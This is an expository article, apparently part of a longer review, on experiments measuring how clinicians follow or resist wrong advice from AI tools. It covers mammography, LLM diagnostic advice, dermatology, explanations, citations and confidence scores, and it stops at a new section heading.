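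An ultrasound scan of the aorta would take a few minutes, but the machine is in another room and eleven people are waiting. The scan seems less worthwhile to the physician if she is already sure of the diagnosis, and the program has been right about nearly every patient she has checked this month. Then the nurse reports a drop in the man's blood pressure. The physician might have suspected bleeding if she'd had no diagnosis in mind, but she attributes the drop to the morphine he had twenty minutes ago.

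Doctors made this kind of mistake long before they had software, and a colleague's offhand remark about a kidney stone could have started the same chain. The program differs mainly in that it produces an assessment of every patient, with a number attached, and has a track record that the physician has seen for herself. Not every wrong decision involves all of these steps, since a radiologist can miss a tumour that the software left unmarked and never reinterpret anything.

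### Anchoring, reduced attention and reasoned deference

Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgement to shift towards the first answer they see, whatever its source. If anchoring explains why clinicians follow wrong advice, timing should matter much more than the program's reputation. Clinicians would follow a wrong suggestion more often when they saw it before forming a view, even if they knew the program was unreliable. There is some evidence that timing matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes a researcher whose team found that people, including physicians, deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. But a physician who sees an answer first may also stop looking for others, so a timing effect doesn't prove that anchoring is responsible.

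Reduced attention means the clinician gathers less evidence, for example by looking at less of the image or ordering fewer tests, because the AI seems to have done the job. Electronic record logs can reveal this, as can eye tracking, which can distinguish a radiologist who never looked at a tumour from one who looked at it and dismissed it. Reduced attention also plausibly explains many omission errors, because when the AI marks nothing, the clinician has no wrong finding to anchor on.

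Clinicians who follow wrong advice may have had good reason to defer to the software, even if it looks like a lapse. Suppose that a clinician answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 70 per cent of patients, the software does so for 90 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree, the software is right 79 per cent of the time. A clinician who always gave way would be wrong in about one disagreement in five, and each of those errors would be a harmful reversal, from a right answer to a wrong one. Even so, always giving way would produce fewer errors than never doing so. Clinicians who defer for this reason can be expected to examine the evidence as thoroughly as they would alone, and to give way less often once they learn that a tool is mediocre.

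One experiment could separate the three causes by showing clinicians the same wrong suggestion either before or after they make a first judgement, describing the tool to half of them as mediocre, and recording what they all look at. Researchers have more often varied only whether the advice was right, which measures the harm but does not identify its cause.

### Wrong readings and missing marks

Clinicians were following wrong computer advice before deep learning. Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, had hospital residents interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity, with and without the computer's printed reading. The printout helped overall, but when it was wrong, residents agreed with its mistake about 68 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent when they had not seen it. People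 evidently make many of the same mistakes as the computer even without seeing its reading.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied omission errors in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*. Computer-aided detection is an older technology that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. Twenty readers judged 60 cases with the marks, and 19 other readers judged the same cases without them. The researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. Readers who had the marks detected fewer of the cancers overall, and the gap was widest for the ones the software had missed or mismarked.

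The best-known recent experiment tested wrong suggestions rather than missing ones. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which guides follow-up. The suggested category was correct for the first 10 mammograms and deliberately wrong for 12 of the other 40.

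| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the Radiological Society of North America. The very experienced radiologists had practiced for more than 15 years on average, yet they chose the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

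These differences are too large to ignore, but they don't measure how many correct answers the radiologists gave up. Every reading came with a suggestion, so we don't know how the radiologists would have scored on the same mammograms alone. The fall from about 80 to 20 per cent therefore combines the benefit of right suggestions with the damage from wrong ones.

The experiment also gave radiologists reason to defer to the AI. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2. Anyone who believed those ratings would be sensible to follow the AI. The belief was mistaken, but the AI had encouraged it by getting its first 10 suggestions right.

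Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category. Caution may explain part of this. A junior who can't tell whether the AI is right may prefer to risk sending a woman for unnecessary tests rather than leave a cancer untreated. The radiologists read faster as the experiment went on. They may have been checking less, but they were also getting used to an unfamiliar screen.

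#### What eye tracking adds

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about attention. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same ones six weeks later with a commercial AI product. Cameras tracked their eyes both times. The researchers chose 14 cancers that the AI had missed, 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly flagged, and 32 cases that it had judged correctly.

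On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. They also fixed their gaze less often with AI, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47, which supports the idea that people search less when a machine has marked nothing. But that drop of about 6 per cent seems small beside the loss of nearly half the detections. Because the gaze rate is averaged over the whole image, it doesn't show whether readers failed to look at the tumour or looked at it and took the absence of a mark as reassurance.

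When the AI raised false alarms, readers' specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, unexpectedly rose from 21 to 39 per cent. Simply following the AI would have led them to recall more healthy women. The AI's scores may partly explain the result. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI put suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 per cent. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding on it without AI, but only two did so with AI. A radiologist worried about a shadow could well have found a score of 35 per cent reassuring.

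Another possible explanation is the order of the readings, since everyone read without AI first and with AI second. If the readers had become generally more reluctant to recall women by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, as they did. Having half of them start with the AI would have tested this.

Another eye-tracking experiment shows that a narrower search can also be useful. It involved 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, Technology Networks reports. According to *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), the radiologists were more accurate with AI support, and they spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The same shift of attention would be harmful if the AI had left the cancer unmarked.

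### Altered advice from a language model

A physician can check a language model's reasons for flaws, whereas a mark on an image gives a radiologist no reasons to check. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians trained to look for such flaws do so. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

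In the summer of 2025, the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a language model then over a year old. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know who was in which group graded the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

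The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average and the group with altered advice 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with altered advice. Since half of the altered group's cases contained no errors, the loss in the other half was probably much larger than the average, perhaps 28 points if the errors did no harm elsewhere. About 70 per cent of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

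#### Is this automation bias?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general. Physicians would presumably also do worse if a consultant's letter or a textbook misled them. Automation bias is specific to machines, and the lower scores after wrong advice don't establish that it mattered whether the advice came from a machine.

Another control group would show whether attributing the wrong advice to AI changed its effect. This group would receive the same altered recommendations, word for word, under a human specialist's name. If it lost as much accuracy as the group that believed the advice came from GPT-4o, the trial would have measured the effect of wrong advice from any source. If the GPT-4o group lost more, the difference would be due to the attribution to AI. The GPT-4o group might also lose less, because physicians might be more willing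 to doubt a chatbot than a specialist.

The objection is right about the mechanism, but a hospital has reason to worry either way, because patients whose physician follows a wrong recommendation are no better off if a human colleague could have misled the physician just as easily. The mechanism matters more for choosing a remedy. If physicians trust machines too much, it makes sense to teach them about the weaknesses of language models, but if they believe any fluent and confident source, they need practice in checking claims from all sources. The trial can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, because every participant had taken it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a later trial, tested small prompts as a remedy.

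There was also no group without AI, so nobody knows whether physicians with altered advice did worse than they would have alone. LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works, reports that 58 physicians in an earlier trial by the same researchers scored 71 per cent on average with GPT-4o and 43 per cent with conventional resources. The cases and physicians were different, so the two trials' scores aren't directly comparable. But it is quite possible that a model with errors in half of its answers still raised physicians' average score, while causing mistakes they would not otherwise have made.

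### When patients' outcomes contradict the software

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians discover the software's mistakes when they see what happens to their patients, with 223 physicians in two experiments. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and learned immediately whether the patient had recovered.

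In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, regardless of their label. Yet physicians gave the drug to 89 per cent of patients labelled "highly sensitive" and only 56 per cent of those labelled "lowly sensitive". On average, about 10 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients went without a drug they would have received under the other label. About 5 of those 10 would have recovered with the drug but not without it.

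At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both, since the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points. On average, they answered 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. Their main error was therefore to overrate the drug for the group the AI had recommended it for, while their estimate for the group they had undertreated was almost exactly right.

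In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians gave it to 78 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 per cent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero.

The likely reason is that the labels influenced which evidence the physicians collected. The average physician gave the useless drug to 23 or 24 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 recover. That left only 6 or 7 untreated, too few to make it obvious that untreated patients recovered just as often. Among the "lowly sensitive" patients, the average physician treated 11 and saw about 8 recover. Someone who counted recoveries after treatment, rather than comparing recovery rates with and without it, would conclude that the drug worked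 and that it worked better in the "highly sensitive" group. In line with this, physicians who gave more doses rated the drug as more effective, although a correlation can't show whether giving more doses led to the higher ratings or the reverse.

Vinas and colleagues accept that this may not be a bias. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or whether anyone had tested the AI, and may have assumed that someone had validated it. Doctors normally work within classifications and protocols based on far more patients than they will ever see, so they have good reason not to abandon one after a few surprising results. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 17 "lowly sensitive" patients and saw about 12 recover. If the true recovery rate were only 50 per cent, at least 12 of 17 patients would still recover about 7 per cent of the time.

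Deference explains the second experiment less well. The instructions said that nobody had yet proved the drug effective, and physicians saw untreated patients recover as often as treated ones. The AI's labels did imply that the drug worked for somebody, so treating according to them was defensible. But the final question was about the drug, and physicians rated it 67.6 out of 100 after seeing the outcomes of 60 patients, which is harder to defend because the drug was useless.

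Unlike the participants in this experiment, physicians usually know something about the disease and can take the patient's history into account, which ought to help them notice a bad classification. But they rarely get such prompt feedback, which could make errors harder to notice.

### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Some wrong advice is less persuasive. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) showed 24 images of skin lesions to 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. The dermatologists rated each lesion on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", then saw the AI's rating beside their own and could change theirs. The researchers made the AI misclassify 5 of the lesions, chosen at random, and truthfully told the dermatologists that it was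 about 80 per cent accurate.

The dermatologists rarely changed their answers. In the 1,384 cases where they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 139 times (a RAIR of 10 per cent). In the 569 cases where they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 487 times (an RSR of 86 per cent). Their accuracy rose from 63.9 to 64.9 per cent, but would have reached 79 per cent if they had always followed the AI.

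These dermatologists resisted wrong advice, but they were not good at telling it from correct advice. They switched in 14 per cent of the cases where switching hurt and 10 per cent of those where it helped. Accuracy still rose slightly because the AI was right much more often than wrong. The dermatologists did a little better when measured by how far they moved the sliders, giving slightly more weight to correct advice on average. Küper and colleagues counted any rating near the middle of the scale as incorrect, so some of the dermatologists recorded as giving up a right answer had only become less sure of it.

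When the dermatologists and the AI disagreed, the AI was right 71 per cent of the time, but the dermatologists switched to its answer in only 11 per cent of these cases. They would have switched far more often if their deference had been reasoned. The reason may be the self-anchoring that Campagner and colleagues describe, since the dermatologists could still see their own first rating on the screen when the advice appeared.

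A Swedish experiment on ear infections makes this more plausible. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 primary care physicians and medical students to diagnose 21 photographs of eardrums. Participants then diagnosed the same photographs in a new order, with suggestions from an invented AI that was right about 18 of the 21. They had to give a fresh diagnosis rather than revise one in front of them. They were much more open to the advice than the dermatologists, with a RAIR of 51 per cent, and much easier to mislead, with an RSR of 46 per cent.

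Some of that switching had nothing to do with the AI. Participants changed a correct first diagnosis 9 per cent of the time even when the AI agreed with it. The two experiments also differed in specialty, participants' training and what participants knew about the AI, so only a direct comparison could establish how much of the gap came from displaying participants' first answers on the screen.

### Experience, difficulty and the tool's reputation

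More experienced clinicians are usually somewhat less likely to follow wrong advice, but researchers disagree on how much less. The clearest case is *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery that can burst. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. All three groups did about equally well without AI, so the very experienced readers seem to have done better with AI by resisting its false marks rather than by being more skilled at the task. However, the study had only nine readers.

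Hedman and colleagues found that experience gave less protection. On the three photographs that the AI got wrong, accuracy among physicians with at least 11 years' experience fell from 56 per cent without AI to 36 per cent with it. Among those with up to 5 years' experience, it fell from 40 to 24 per cent. The senior physicians got more answers right with AI mainly because they had started with more. They gave up a correct diagnosis about 47 per cent of the time when the AI contradicted it, compared with about 55 per cent for the junior physicians.

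Liu and colleagues found that less experienced clinicians also have more to gain from AI advice. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, which combined 12 studies and 67,700 evaluations, found that AI assistance improved accuracy most among clinicians who weren't dermatologists and least among dermatologists. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, more experienced dermatologists were slightly better at resisting wrong advice and slightly worse at accepting right advice. Teaching junior doctors to be as sceptical as senior ones could therefore stop them from correcting some of their mistakes, as well as from abandoning right answers.

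Difficulty matters because clinicians need grounds for rejecting a suggestion. The three photographs that Hedman and colleagues paired with wrong advice were harder than the rest. Without AI, participants got 41 per cent of them right, compared with 67 per cent of the others. A physician who can't reliably tell fluid behind the eardrum from an acute infection has little basis for overruling an AI's diagnosis. Telling clinicians to think harder won't fill gaps in their knowledge, and such gaps contribute about as much to diagnostic error in general as biased thinking does, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*.

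Clinicians sometimes trust AI less when a case is hard. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, had 59 nurses and 9 physicians accept or reject an AI's recommendation in 21 written cases. Participants trusted the AI about half a point less on a seven-point scale in cases they considered difficult.

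In the same experiment, the AI gave wrong recommendations in 11 of the 21 cases, an unusually high error rate. Participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right, and they earned points for rejecting wrong advice. They still accepted 50 per cent of the wrong recommendations, while rejecting 16 per cent of the right ones. They also reported trusting the wrong recommendations less than the right ones, which means that many accepted advice they doubted. Most participants were nurses, who don't normally make diagnoses alone, and they had only short descriptions to work from.

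Visible mistakes reduce trust in an AI. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 radiographers and radiography students used an AI that was right about only 12 of 21 sets of bone X-rays, and their trust in it fell during the study. But the trust clinicians report is a poor predictor of what they do. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, stated trust explained about 6 per cent of the variation in how much dermatologists relied on the AI. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians who considered the AI reliable were no more likely than the others to treat according to its labels.

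Clinicians' beliefs about how a tool was tested may matter more than their general attitude to AI. Vinas and colleagues expect that physicians would have paid more attention to the outcomes if the instructions had called the AI experimental. Researchers could easily test this by telling some physicians that the AI is experimental and others that it has passed a large clinical trial. If the description made no difference, reasoned deference would be a much less convincing explanation of their behaviour.

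All of these experiments planted far more errors than a good product would make, because researchers need enough wrong advice to study how clinicians respond to it. They also used unusual mixtures of patients. Two thirds of the mammograms in Taib and colleagues' experiment showed cancer, while radiologists in the standard arm of a large Swedish screening trial found about 5 cancers in every 1,000 women, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. A radiologist who has gone months without seeing the AI miss anything may check it much less carefully than one who knows the researchers chose difficult cases.

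A higher rate of over-reliance doesn't necessarily mean more harm, though. Suppose one tool is wrong about 20 patients in 100 and clinicians follow 40 per cent of its mistakes, while another is wrong about 2 in 100 and they follow 80 per cent. The second tool has twice the rate of over-reliance, but it leads to wrong decisions about fewer than 2 patients in 100, compared with 8 for the first.

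## How explanations, citations and stated confidence change reliance

Many developers and regulators hoped that explanations would help clinicians recognise wrong recommendations. For example, an X-ray classifier might report a pneumothorax because it has learned to recognise the tubes that doctors insert to treat one. A radiologist cannot tell this from the score alone, but might notice it if the explanation highlighted the tube in colour.

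Explanations can also make clinicians more likely to accept a wrong answer, because it can come with good reasons that make it more persuasive. For example, the program that mistook a leaking aorta for a kidney stone could have cited the sudden pain in the man's side, which was real and typical of a stone.

### When an explanation exposes an error

An explanation helps clinicians catch errors only if it looks different when the answer is wrong. Suppose physicians switch to the software's answer whenever they find its explanation convincing, and otherwise keep their own. RAIR is then the share of useful corrections that come with a convincing explanation, and 1 − RSR is the share of misleading recommendations that come with one. In the earlier example of 100 patients with chest pain, physicians working without the software were right for 70 patients. Only the software was right for 20 patients,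 and only the physicians were right for 10.

| Convincing when the software is right | Convincing when it is wrong | Errors repaired | Harmful reversals | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10 | 5 | 75 |
| 80% | 80% | 16 | 8 | 78 |
| 80% | 20% | 16 | 2 | 84 |

Making every explanation more convincing raises both accuracy and harmful reversals, as with the persuasive display in that example. The physicians score above the software's 80 only in the third row, where its wrong answers come with weaker explanations.

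A flaw in an explanation can be hard to see. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma and a heart rate of 194. A language model recommended adenosine, reasoning that her heart tracing showed a certain fast rhythm and that adenosine is the standard first treatment for it. With search tools, the same model retrieved a guideline that warned against adenosine in patients like her, because it can severely narrow the airways, and recommended verapamil instead.

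The first explanation contained nothing false, but it left out the asthma. A physician who saw only that explanation would not have noticed the omission unless they already knew that asthma mattered.

### Heatmaps and biased models

The best-known test of whether explanations reveal an AI's errors used deliberately biased AI. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

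Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that contributed most to a prediction. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Such heatmaps should help clinicians notice the bias, because bone density is poor evidence of a lung infection.

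Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell from that baseline.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss from the biased models (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial didn't rule out a useful effect, but even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done about 4 points worse than with no AI. MDedge reports that most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians accepted diagnoses their patients didn't have.

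Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap means. A heatmap can highlight the ribs without showing that the model is estimating the patient's age. The clinicians in this trial had a median age of 34 and answered a web survey. Radiologists might have read the heatmaps better. The models and heatmaps date from 2022, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest as a test of products.

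Heatmaps have added little in some other experiments too. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with an AI's predictions and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw heatmaps, a further gain too small to distinguish from chance. Yet in a survey of 97 clinicians that the review also covers, heatmaps got high ratings for trust and ease of understanding.

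Some explanations do raise accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the mean balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 76 dermatologists was 79.9 per cent with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7 per cent with explanations added. These explanations resembled a dermatologist's own reasoning, which may make them easier to check than a coloured patch on the image. However, 20 of the 76 did worse with the explanations, and the average doesn't show whether the explanations exposed the AI's errors or just persuaded dermatologists to accept more of its correct answers.

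### Written explanations for lay people and physicians

A language model can explain an image diagnosis in words rather than with a heatmap. Orson Xu and colleagues compared the two in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, testing lay people and primary care physicians on images of skin. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that the AI's prediction appeared with a confidence level alone, with similar images, with a heatmap, or with a language model's plain-language explanation.

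*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) describes a study in which lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous. When the AI was right, written explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4 per cent, more than the prediction alone or similar images did. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 per cent with written explanations and 14.6 per cent with the prediction alone. The explanations also often made people more confident in their wrong answers.

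Zewe reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. This may be because such explanations contain no specific claim that a reader could check and find false.

Lay people still did better on average with the AI, because it was usually right. If the two figures for written explanations are percentage points, the gain outweighs the loss when the AI is right about more than roughly 61 per cent of the images.

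The physicians, who had the harder task of listing possible skin diseases, resisted the AI's mistakes much better. Their accuracy improved by 25.8 per cent with the bare prediction and 17.7 per cent with a written explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that the explanations raised or lowered their accuracy. The explanations did make the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right, Digital Health Insights reports, and this could help a physician decide when to ask a specialist.

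Xu suggests that physicians check the explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas lay people use it to form an opinion. This fits the finding that the people who did worst alone deferred most to the AI. But the two groups had different tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of medical training. Training also doesn't always protect against AI errors, since the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial were 11 percentage points less accurate when shown a biased model's predictions.

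### Citations

A citation may be more useful than a model's own account of its reasoning because a clinician can check the answer against a source that the model didn't write, although clinicians may not do so. Yan and colleagues had three physicians compare a language model's reasoning with and without search tools on 315 cases. The physicians preferred the version with tools, which showed its searches and their results, in 84 per cent of cases.

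The physicians also ranked the final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. The version with tools came first in 49 per cent of cases, the version without tools in 32 per cent and an older model in 19 per cent. One of the criteria was willingness to adopt the advice without extensively checking the literature, so seeing that a model had consulted sources may have made physicians feel less need to consult any themselves. They ranked some wrong answers first, but they never diagnosed the cases on their own, so the rankings can't show whether the model would have changed a decision.

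#### The CORA study

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured such changes directly. They built CORA, a program that answers dermatology questions and shows the passages it used. CORA searches guidelines and a textbook up to three times, stopping once a language model judges the results sufficient. Another language model then answers from the ten most relevant passages and lists the ones it used.

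Searching makes models' answers more accurate, regardless of how it affects readers. Chanda and colleagues tested this with questions from case reports that appeared after the models' training had ended, and kept only those for which CORA found enough material. With searching, accuracy rose from 37.5 to 60.2 per cent for the weakest of five models and from 77.1 to 80.5 per cent for the strongest, GPT-5.

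The physicians used a version of CORA built on Llama-4 Scout, a weaker model that a clinic could run on its own computers. There were 46 participants from 21 countries, and 20 of the physicians had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions. For every question, they chose an answer alone and then saw CORA's answer with its passages. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether the answer seemed correct, before keeping or changing their original choice.

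The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent before they saw CORA's answer to 82.6 per cent afterwards. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one did worse. The counts of changed answers partly depend on how often CORA itself was right.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician first right | 473 | 48 | 521 |
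| Physician first wrong | 171 | 44 | 215 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 per cent, so the physicians would have done better to copy its answer every time. They adopted 110 of its 171 useful corrections (a RAIR of 64.3 per cent) and kept 31 of the 48 answers that only they had right (an RSR of 64.6 per cent). In other words, they turned down 61 correct recommendations and caught 31 errors. They also abandoned 6 right answers with which CORA had agreed. The assisted physicians' total is therefore

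644 − 61 + 31 − 6 = 608 right answers.

This is a large improvement on the 521 they got right alone, but it falls short of complementarity.

#### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

How the physicians responded to CORA depended heavily on whether they thought at least one passage supported its answer.

| | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
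| Adopted CORA's right answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own right answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When no passage seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians switched to it in 34 per cent of the cases where switching helped and 8 per cent of those where it hurt. When a passage did seem supportive, they switched in 77 per cent and 65 per cent respectively. Physicians who believed they had seen supporting evidence were only slightly more likely to accept good advice than bad. In total, physicians gave up 17 right answers for wrong ones from CORA, 15 of them when a passage seemed supportive.

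Chanda and colleagues attribute the problem to passages that concern the right disease or drug but don't show that the answer is correct. Suppose a program recommends isotretinoin for a pregnant woman with severe acne and cites a genuine guideline passage that recommends it for severe acne. The recommendation is dangerous because isotretinoin causes birth defects, but a physician who checked only that the passage existed and mentioned the drug would find nothing wrong.

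The citations still gave some indication of whether an answer was right, but not enough for physicians to rely on. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and the majority judged that a cited passage supported 143 of CORA's 168 right answers (85 per cent) and 11 of its 24 wrong ones (46 per cent).

Deferring to an answer with apparent support was also reasonable. In cases where only CORA or only the physician was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 with apparent support and 50 of 75 without it. Because CORA was right twice as often as the physician even without apparent support, a rule that used only apparent support to choose between their answers could not have beaten CORA's 87.5 per cent.

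#### Limits of the CORA study

The fall in RSR from 92.0 to 34.8 per cent is less certain than these figures suggest, because the lower one comes from only 23 decisions (a different 23 from the overturned answers) and has a confidence interval of 17 to 53 per cent. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those already inclined to accept it may have rated its sources more generously. To find out whether apparent support causes over-reliance, researchers would have to randomly pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely match the topic, or with no passages.

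The study also had no group without citations, and none that simply got a second chance to think about the question. It therefore can't separate the effect of the citations from the effects of CORA's answers or of reconsidering. It also required physicians to rate every passage and hid the names of the guidelines and textbook. In a clinic, busy physicians don't have to read the sources, and a respected guideline's name may reassure them enough to skip the reading. Over-reliance could easily be worse there.

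### What a confidence score can tell a clinician

Many AI systems give a confidence score, which seems a simpler way to warn of errors than an explanation. The score is well calibrated if it matches the share of answers that prove right. For example, when a well-calibrated program gives answers for 100 patients at 80 per cent confidence, about 80 of the answers are right. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, distinguish calibration from metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

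Consider three invented programs that each choose among several diagnoses and are right about 80 patients in 100.

| Program | Stated confidence | Patients | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| B | 90% | 80 | 72 |
| | 40% | 20 | 8 |
| C | 99% | 80 | 72 |
| | 80% | 20 | 8 |

Program A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every patient the same score, so the score can't help anyone decide when to overrule it. Suppose a physician is right about 70 per cent of patients in every group. With program A, the physician does best by always following it, which gives 80 right answers out of 100. With program B, the physician can follow the 80 confident answers, of which 72 are right, and use their own judgment for the other 20 patients, getting 14 right, for a total of 86.

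Program C separates right from wrong answers just as well as B but is overconfident. A physician who believes its stated 80 per cent will follow it every time and get 80 right. One who has learned to distrust this program's answers when it states 80 per cent can get 86 right. Developers can often correct this overconfidence after training by converting the scores to more accurate ones. Program A's problem is harder to fix, and Li and Steyvers note that improving sensitivity usually means changing the model's design or training.

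Sensitivity here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A sensitivity of 0.5 means confidence gives no information about correctness, and 1 means every right answer has a higher confidence score than every wrong one. Program A has a sensitivity of 0.5, and B and C both have 0.75.

A physician gains most by following the program whenever it is more likely than the physician to be right, given its stated confidence. Let *h* be the physician's accuracy and *m* the program's. Let *R* be the share of the program's right answers that fall below the level of confidence at which the physician should start following it, and *W* the share of its wrong answers that do. The formula that Li and Steyvers derive then amounts to

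accuracy together = m × (1 − R) + h × [m × R + (1 − m) × W].

The first part is the program's right answers that the physician accepts, and the second is the cases that the physician decides correctly alone. For program B, 8 of the 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones come with low confidence, so *R* is 0.1 and *W* is 0.6. This gives 0.72 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.86, as before.

The formula assumes, optimistically, that clinicians know how accurate they are and what the program's scores really mean. The example also assumes that the 20 patients who are difficult for the program are no harder than usual for the physician. If the physician were right about only 9 of them instead of 14, the total would fall from 86 to 81, barely better than the program alone.

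#### Five AIs that differed in accuracy and sensitivity

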